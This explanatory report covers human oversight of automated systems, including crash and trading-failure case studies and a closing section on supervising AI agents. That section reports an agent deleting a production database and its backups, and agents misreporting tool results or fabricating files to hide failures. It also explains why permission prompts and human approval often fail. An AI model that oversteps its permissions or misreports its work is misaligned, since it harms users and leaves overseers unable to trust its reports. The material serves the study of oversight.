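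Three months also seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, in which case they might recover quickly once they knew it was off. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not show that AI does lasting harm to their skills.

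### Judging first, explanations and feedback

To reduce reliance on a system, reviewers can judge each case before seeing its answer, but this did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap may be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the gap, based on the spread of scores in each group, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to about 27 points against it.

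Radiologists using the safety net in the German screening study also judged first, with better results, but there the machine was catching the radiologists' errors. In the heart-sound trial, people had to catch the machine's errors, and they often abandoned a right answer when the machine's answer was different. Judging first might work better if reviewers had to give a reason for changing their answers, or if a second person settled disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may help doctors keep their skills, although it takes more time.

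Explanations have so far done little to help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence had no significant effect on the combined performance of humans and AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how much each characteristic, including gender, raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The professionals still passed on the discrimination, although they could see it in the explanation.

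*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers.

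The reanalysis compared a person and an AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but got no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people use feedback to learn which explanations suggest an error.

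None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. Their argument still weakens the case that people are inherently bad at overseeing AI, because few people become good at a task without learning when they were wrong.

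It is hard to give reviewers feedback on errors that nobody detected, but a hospital that audits a random sample of cases already has some of the right answers. Showing them to the original reviewers would make the audit more useful at little extra cost.

### Planted errors and workload

Planting known errors among ordinary cases is another way to give reviewers feedback, and it also measures their catch rate. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends this to executives who rely on human review. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

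The study by Evans and others suggests a way to address AESIA's worry that planted errors could cause real errors in live use. Its planted mammograms came from past patients whose results the researchers already knew, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. An office could add old benefit claims with known errors to its reviewers' queue, as long as it removes them before any payment changes.

A test should also include outputs known to be right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. This takes more cases. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to review 300 right outputs without overriding any to show that her wrong-override rate is probably below 1%, which is about the limit for the system in the first example. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. The reviews could be spread over several months of normal work, or across a team if the office only needs an average.

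It is less clear whether planted errors make reviewers better at finding real ones. Reviewers who see more errors may come to expect them and look harder, as the radiologists apparently did when half of the images showed cancer. But they may also learn to recognise the planted cases. If an office plants only obvious mistakes, its reviewers could get very good at finding those without getting better at finding subtle ones.

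Limits on time and workload are sensible but would not be enough. Participants in the heart-sound trial had only 40 cases, could rest halfway through and could replay the recordings without a time limit, yet most did not notice the failure. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness, time pressure and competing tasks to make oversight harder in practice. There is little basis for a specific limit, such as 50 cases a day, so an organisation would have to test how the share of errors its reviewers catch changes over a shift.

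Which cases reviewers check matters at least as much. Among the 10,000 referred cases in the earlier example, 12% were wrong, and the limit for wrong overrides was about 9.5%. If the same reviewers checked all 100,000 cases, of which 2% were wrong, the limit would be about 1.4%. Reviewers' own mistakes do less harm when they concentrate on cases where errors are common, but audits must then catch the errors in the other cases.

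A few other remedies have some support. According to HCAMag, bias in the résumé study fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias. That presumably left most of the bias in place. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest splitting a task so that the AI does only the parts it does better than people. Only three of their experiments tried this, and the result was promising but very uncertain (*g* = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

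### Green's critique and the replies

If reviewers often miss errors, a law that requires review may do harm by making a bad system seem safe. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries outside Europe that already require some human involvement.

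Besides calling human review ineffective, Green argues that it lets an agency defend an unreliable algorithm, one it could not defend on its merits, by pointing to the official who checks each decision. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the software company can blame that official. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would also have a say in the decision.

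*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which having a human in the loop made people more willing to use an automated system but made the resulting decisions less accurate. If officials and voters react the same way, human review could help an agency win acceptance for a system while making its decisions worse.

Gaube and colleagues share some of Green's concerns. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They recommend designing oversight better and accepting that it cannot deal with every risk. Berger and colleagues respond differently. Their reanalysis suggests that the evidence for human failure comes mostly from people who had no chance to learn.

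Even weak reviewers can catch some errors when an AI fails completely. When every recommendation in the heart-sound trial was wrong, participants still got 58% of the cases right, while the AI alone would have got none. But in the first block, their involvement reduced accuracy from 90% to 81%. Counting all errors equally, and considering only those two blocks, review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time. A hospital that monitored the system's results would switch it off long before it failed that often.

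The insurance argument is stronger when a system is only moderately accurate, or when one type of error is much worse than the other. It is also stronger when nobody monitors overall results, although the organisation should probably start monitoring them.

One difficulty with Green's proposal is that reviewers' behaviour can change after an agency has tested it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. The agency would therefore have to repeat the test after launch, even if the first one succeeded.

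For some decisions, it is also hard to say what a successful test would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of hiring. An overseer under Article 14 has to protect applicants' fundamental rights, so she can't simply apply the software company's statistical measure of fairness. She has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. If nobody knows what an unbiased decision would have been, it is difficult to prove that the AI swayed her.

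Green's argument seems convincing against untested human review, and most human review is probably untested. It is less convincing as a claim about what people can do, because they classified birds well and few experiments gave them feedback. Either way, an agency that uses human review to justify an algorithm should test that review first.

### Checking the basis of a recommendation

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports doctors' decisions can fall outside the FDA's medical device rules if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute.

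Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are working poorly. A doctor can reach her own view if the program displays the kidney test result and the guideline it used, but not if it displays only "reduce dose". The head-scan tool could not use this exemption however well it explained its results, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images.

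The test is a reasonable way to sort software, since an error that a doctor cannot check is more dangerous than one she can. But the Greek teachers could see everything they needed to give the right mark, in a list of only five answers, and when the mark was too harsh they left about half of the error in place on average. A doctor with a full clinic may do no better with a page of test results. A developer that wants to rely on this condition could check how well doctors do by giving them recommendations, some of them wrong, with the basis for each on the screen, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject.

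## Getting a person to act in time

Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, but a person overseeing a car or a trading system may have only seconds. If she notices an error too late, the harm is the same as if she had missed it.

The time she needs has five parts. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then her action has to take effect. She can prevent the harm only if

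notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time before harm

Suppose an operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard. One robot is heading for a worker 12 metres away at 2 metres per second, so it will reach him in six seconds. The operator takes three seconds to look at the right part of the screen, two to understand what she sees, one to decide and half a second to press "stop". The robot takes another second to stop. The total is 7.5 seconds, so the robot hits the worker even though the operator made no mistake.

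An alarm that reduces the noticing time to one second would cut the total to 5.5 seconds, which is just enough. Halving the robot's speed would give the operator 12 seconds without any alarm. But these are typical times. If she is busy with another robot and takes five seconds to notice, the total is 9.5 seconds, so a designer who adds the alarm also needs to know how long the slowest responses take.

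If a person cannot reliably act in time, the system has to reach a safe state on its own. A robot, for example, could stop whenever a sensor detects something within two metres. The draft European standard on oversight has headings for reaction time and for cases where real-time intervention is infeasible.

The same calculation applies in offices, where the times are in days. If a claimant's rent is due in ten days and the office takes three weeks to reach her file, even an excellent reviewer will be too late. The closest equivalent to a safe state may be to continue paying her until someone has reviewed her case.

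### Handing over a car

Engineers commonly describe automated driving using the six levels in J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The levels differ mainly in who has to respond when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The driver, sometimes with help from the system | The driver, immediately, with or without an alert |
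| 3 | The system, in certain conditions | The driver, after a request to take over |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system |

At Level 2, the car may steer and brake for long periods, but the driver has to keep watching. UN Regulation 171, which covers these systems, leaves responsibility with the driver because the system does not completely take over the driving.

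UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver do something else until she has to take over. According to the summary on MarkLines, an automotive information site, the system must manage all situations while active, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When she has to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and immediately suspends any film or other activity on the car's own displays. If she does not respond properly, the system must be able to stop the car.

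An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed for these systems to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes and the fallback manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. If a driver has ten seconds to respond, a car at that speed travels about 360 metres in that time. It would reach an overturned lorry 100 metres ahead in less than three seconds, so the system must deal with the lorry alone.

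The request to take over is a referral, so the system makes it only if it detects that it needs help. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road when the system misses something, but the rules allow a Level 3 driver to watch a film, and she will get no request if the system mistakes a lorry for a bridge. A Level 3 system therefore has to miss far fewer hazards than a Level 2 system to be equally safe.

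### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, which was meant to drive a fixed route without help. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

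| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency; holds back braking for one second; gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
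| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes control | Starts to steer |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and then often treated her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. It tracked her across the road for over four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car, and it reported no fault.

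Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. By then, braking within the system's limit could not prevent it, so the system planned a gentle slowdown instead.

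The delay probably mattered a great deal. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that it could slow by an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, where 1 *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rough calculation suggests that if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to work and then slowed the car at that rate, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph. People are much more likely to survive a collision at the lower speed.

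The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert had told her that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One takeover is weak evidence about drivers in general, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was clearly too late to help. Even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have given her less than half the three seconds she had needed earlier.

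The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and its summary of the investigation lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing causes. Uber used to put two people in each car but had reduced that to one. It could check on operators using video from inside the cars but rarely did. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and people lose vigilance when they watch for something that almost never happens.

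Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. The result still suggests that a simpler, separate system could have acted when the operator had too little time to do so.

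After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on, and changed its own software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. The software now also brakes as hard as its limit allows when it can't avoid a collision but can make it less severe. The braking changes seem especially valuable because they still work if both operators look away.

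### The 737 MAX

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who noticed the danger too late, the pilots in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX noticed within seconds that something was wrong, but they also had to work out what it was. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

Both aircraft had MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down if the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS is conventional control software, not AI, but it also could not detect its own error. It used one sensor's reading at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight, the gap reached 59 degrees. MCAS acted on the false reading and pushed the nose down.

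According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure that included switching off the electric motor that MCAS used. On that basis, Boeing classified unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four categories. The category determines how strict the safety requirements are, so the assumption about pilots directly affected the aircraft's design.

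Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator but reproduced only the nose-down movement. In the real flights, the same false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's and first officer's sides disagreed. The pilots had to decide which problem to deal with first. Boeing had relied on them to respond to several symptoms at once as well as pilots in the simulator had responded to one.

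The Lion Air crew had more time than the operator in Tempe. They noticed the movement and corrected it more than 20 times in about six minutes, but did not fully correct the last few. As long as the false reading continued, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after each correction. An override is much less useful if the system can undo it while the person is still looking for the cause.

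The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already pointing too far down, so they still had to pull hard on the controls. Switching off a faulty system does not always undo what it has already done. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the motor, and the crew landed safely. He told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft took off again with the same difference between its sensor readings, so that crew's success did not protect the next one.

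Flight Safety Foundation reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said neither crew responded as Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had expected. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report, and addressed its seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a fault could cause, and the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

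Boeing changed MCAS too. According to Air101 (2019), an aviation blog, an FAA official told Congress that the revised version would compare both sensors and would not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would also activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors on both flights differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so with this check MCAS should not have activated. Because the check needs no response from the pilots, it is a more dependable safeguard than asking them to diagnose the fault faster.

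### Too many requests at once

The person who helps a driverless car may be in an office many miles away. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The proposal for a companion regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also includes monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

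One remote worker can help many cars, as long as they do not all need help at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each asks for help about once every 50 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute. Its 20 staff can each clear two requests a minute, or 40 in total, so it seems to have twice as many people as it needs.

Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and the cars send 60 requests a minute. Staff still clear 40 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after 30 minutes. A new request will then wait 15 minutes. A worker still takes only 30 seconds to answer each one, so nearly all the delay comes before anyone has seen the request.

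| Minutes after the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

If a stopped car starts to cause serious problems after two minutes, the company has only four minutes to do something about the queue. If requests return to 20 a minute after half an hour, staff will still need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. Thirty staff would have prevented the backlog, but ten of them would be needed only during rare emergencies. The company's original estimate failed because the company assumed the cars' problems were unrelated, but a power cut gives them all the same problem.

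On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

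Waymo suspended the service that evening and had the cars pull over, then returned them to depots in groups. Mission Local (2025) reports that the company announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. and that the cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was slightly or severely short of staff.

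Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car did something sensible on its own. Stopping to ask for help is usually safe for one confused car, but it is much less safe for a city when many cars do it at once, because they can block buses and fire engines.

Stalled cars can also block one another. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to move some of them before others can leave, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately. The queue of help requests could then grow as blocked cars send requests too.

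Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". One update to the whole fleet can replace hundreds of separate answers, and it should shorten the queue at far lower cost than hiring more staff. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution. With fewer checks, a person is less likely to look at the scene before a car acts on a misjudgement. The overall effect on safety depends on how many mistakes those checks used to catch, which Waymo has not published.

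Waymo also said it would improve its emergency plans and update its training for firefighters and other emergency workers. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed a need to regulate remote assistance. A regulator could, for example, require companies to test how long vehicles wait for help when a large part of the fleet requests it at once.

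Extra staff would not help if the cars could not contact them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks, and warned that hundreds of stuck cars could be dangerous in an earthquake or fire. A car therefore needs a default response that works without a connection, such as leaving the junction and parking at the first safe place.

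### Knight Capital's unread emails

Waymo's requests went to people whose job was to answer them, but nobody at the US trading firm Knight Capital had the job of reading the automated messages that revealed a fault in its system. The messages arrived almost an hour and a half before the fault did any serious damage, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out these findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

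In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

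On 1 August, the eighth server started using Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customer orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

From 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of staff, who had 89 minutes to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

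Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading.

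In one attempt to fix the problem, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to start using Power Peg as well. They had acted before they understood the problem, although the emails had named the faulty function. Disconnecting the system first would have given them time to find the cause.

Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If those positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. No person could have responded that fast, but an automatic block on new orders could have. A $2 million limit might sometimes have stopped legitimate trading, so Knight might have needed a higher one, but even a block at $100 million would have stopped the orders in under a minute.

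Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Suppose a needless ten-minute halt would have cost it $1 million, while ten more minutes of a real fault would cost $100 million. Disconnecting the system would then be worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was more than about 1%. This is the same reasoning as Chow's rule. Staff are unlikely to do this calculation during a crisis, so a firm needs to decide beforehand when they should disconnect.

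Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software went wrong. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### What an escalation path specifies

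An organisation can avoid many of these delays by deciding in advance what starts an escalation and what happens next. Suppose the head-scan tool marks a blurred scan as unreadable at 2 a.m., and the hospital wants a radiologist's reading within 45 minutes. A repeat scan takes 20 minutes and the reading takes five, which leaves 20 minutes to get someone to respond. The hospital could give the radiologist on call eight minutes to respond, then a substitute another eight, leaving four to arrange something else if neither responds.

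| Part | What to specify | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the escalation | The tool marks a scan unreadable |
| Recipient | One person or role | The radiologist on call |
| Deadline | The time allowed for a response | Eight minutes |
| Authority to stop | What the recipient may do without asking | Order a new scan or switch off the tool |
| Substitute | Who is next, and when | A second radiologist, after eight minutes |
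| Default | What happens if nobody answers | The emergency doctor treats the patient as a possible bleed |

The message should go to one person because each member of a group can assume that somebody else will respond. A message to 20 radiologists at 2 a.m. may go unanswered for the same reason that nobody acted on Knight's emails.

If each radiologist fails to answer in time on 10% of occasions, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on 1%. With 300 unreadable scans a year, the hospital would need its default about three times. It would need the default more often if both radiologists used the same phone network or were often in the same operating theatre. A better substitute would be someone in another building whom the hospital can reach in a different way.

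The default needs as much thought as the rest. If a hospital leaves an unanswered request in the queue, that is itself a decision, and a harmful one for a patient with a bleed. The system should also alert the emergency doctor when the second deadline passes, so that she knows the default has started.

The hospital can test the path by sending an unannounced request at night and timing each step. It should look closely at the slowest responses, because an average of six minutes could include several that took 20 minutes. Such a test can take very little effort. At Knight, one email asking each recipient to reply would probably have shown that nobody was reading the emails.

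A trigger based only on the tool's signals would still miss the bleed that scored 2%, so the hospital also needs a trigger based on the patient's condition, such as increasing drowsiness or new weakness on one side. A nurse who notices these signs cannot prove that the tool was wrong, and she should not have to. If the rules let her call the radiologist for these signs alone, and nobody blames her when the scan turns out to be normal, she is more likely to call while there is still time to treat the bleed.

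## Oversight of AI agents

The head-scan tool gives one result per scan, and a radiologist can read it before anyone acts on it. An *AI agent* works through a task in many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs, send messages or buy things. Many of those steps take effect before anyone looks at them.

Suppose a benefits office tells an agent to merge duplicate claimant files and write to everyone whose payments change. Early on, the agent decides that two files with the same name and date of birth always belong to one person, but 40 such pairs belong to different people. It merges 4,100 pairs of files, recalculates payments and sends 800 letters, including 80 to the people whose files it wrongly merged. Its final report gives the correct numbers of merges and letters, and a manager who reads it has no reason to ask about the 40 wrong merges.

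### Long tasks and final actions

Small errors add up over a long task. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has warned that even a 99% accurate model can go wrong when it plans many steps ahead, as Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. If each step independently has the same chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

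| Steps | All right, with 1% error per step | All right, with 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% |

The table overstates the effect of errors that an agent can notice, such as a program crash. If the agent fixed 80% of its errors, its chance of getting through 100 steps at the 1% error rate would rise from 37% to 82%. But it does not fix errors it hasn't noticed, and later steps may build on them. In the benefits office, one wrong assumption led to 40 wrong merges and 80 wrong letters.

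The office can undo the merges if it kept the original files, but it cannot unsend the letters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably aren't spread evenly, since an agent that emails customers may take irreversible actions all day, while one that edits code may take none for weeks.

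Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what else the agent can access. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a live database along with its backups. The company's CEO claimed the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. A company can normally restore a deleted database from backups, so giving the agent access to both removed the main protection against a mistake.

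Reviewing the final output is a weak safeguard because the agent's account of its work can be wrong too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, cites research on agents that misreported what a tool had returned, or hid a failure by substituting another source or fabricating a file. Experienced programmers who oversee such agents also take shortcuts. Some assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

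### Asking permission

An agent can ask for permission before it acts, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked by default before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this default is safe but prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

Users can also tell Claude Code to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from people changing a default they never liked. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of the requests that reach them.

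Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Planting a dangerous request is a better test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a study that Anthropic published in August, in which 1,053 paid developers each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. They did not know that this was the point of the study, and only 13.6% refused.

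Anthropic also tested "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It would have blocked 89% of the planted commands. Suppose an agent tries to run 1,000 such commands:

| Safeguard | Commands stopped | Commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 136 | 864 |
| Automatic check only | 890 | 110 |
| Automatic check, then a person | 905 | 95 |

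The last row is correct only if the person is as likely to refuse a command that the check missed as any other command. She may well be less likely to, because the check probably misses the less obvious ones.

Anthropic sells the product and was about to make auto mode the default on most of its plans, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Paid testers may also care less about a project than its owner. A full comparison would need the share of harmless commands that each safeguard blocks. Still, the gap is large enough that a permission request alone looks like a very poor defence against a dangerous command.

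### Questions, interruptions and logs

An agent can refer a decision to a person by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask at the wrong moments. The agent in the benefits office would not have asked about its rule for duplicates, because it registered no uncertainty about the rule.

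Some agents pass the task itself to a person. Shivam reports that in 2019, people started about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, Google's service for booking tables by phone, and had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI started. People took part in about 36% of all calls. Meta has tested a similar arrangement for its Muse agent after an insurance company kept hanging up on the AI. These handovers help with failures that are easy to notice, such as a call that ends early, but they also expose the user's details to another person, which worried some of Meta's employees.

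Users can interrupt an agent without waiting for it to ask a question. In Anthropic's data, people with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does before it next stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that the experienced users were still overseeing the agent, but had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a change from gates to switches.

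This is a plausible reading, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. Users interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context in only 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% share also applies to experienced users, they interrupted to correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns. Nobody counted the turns that needed a correction and did not get one. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

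The length of a turn also affects whether the user watches it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to sit through. The longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. A user is much more likely to be doing something else during a turn that long, and those turns may have the most to check.

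Among agents that customers had built, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude produced these figures by classifying single actions. They indicate whether a person had a role, but not whether that person was paying attention, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers made later.

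Logs let a person review each step afterwards, and the best log is one the agent did not write. Here, the benefits database can record every merge itself. Since 40 of the 4,100 merges are wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong merge, which would probably be enough to reveal the faulty rule. Checking the sample at two minutes per merge would take ten hours. If the office does this before it releases the letters, it can still prevent most of the harm.

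The last resort is to shut the agent down. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They discussed cancelling the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access, as part of containing it. In the benefits office, stopping the agent would not stop the mail system from sending letters already in its queue, so the shutdown procedure has to cover the queue too.

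### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agent designs make people worse at overseeing agents. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. To judge well, she has to remember the plan, know what the agent has done and predict what the next step could affect. The agent produces text faster than she can read it and keeps asking for approval. Eventually she stops paying close attention to what she approves, a problem called *approval fatigue*.

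Over a longer period, oversight also "degrades the overseer", as Mitchell and colleagues put it, because she gets less practice at the work itself and knows less about the current state of the project. Bainbridge warned of the same loss of practice among plant supervisors.

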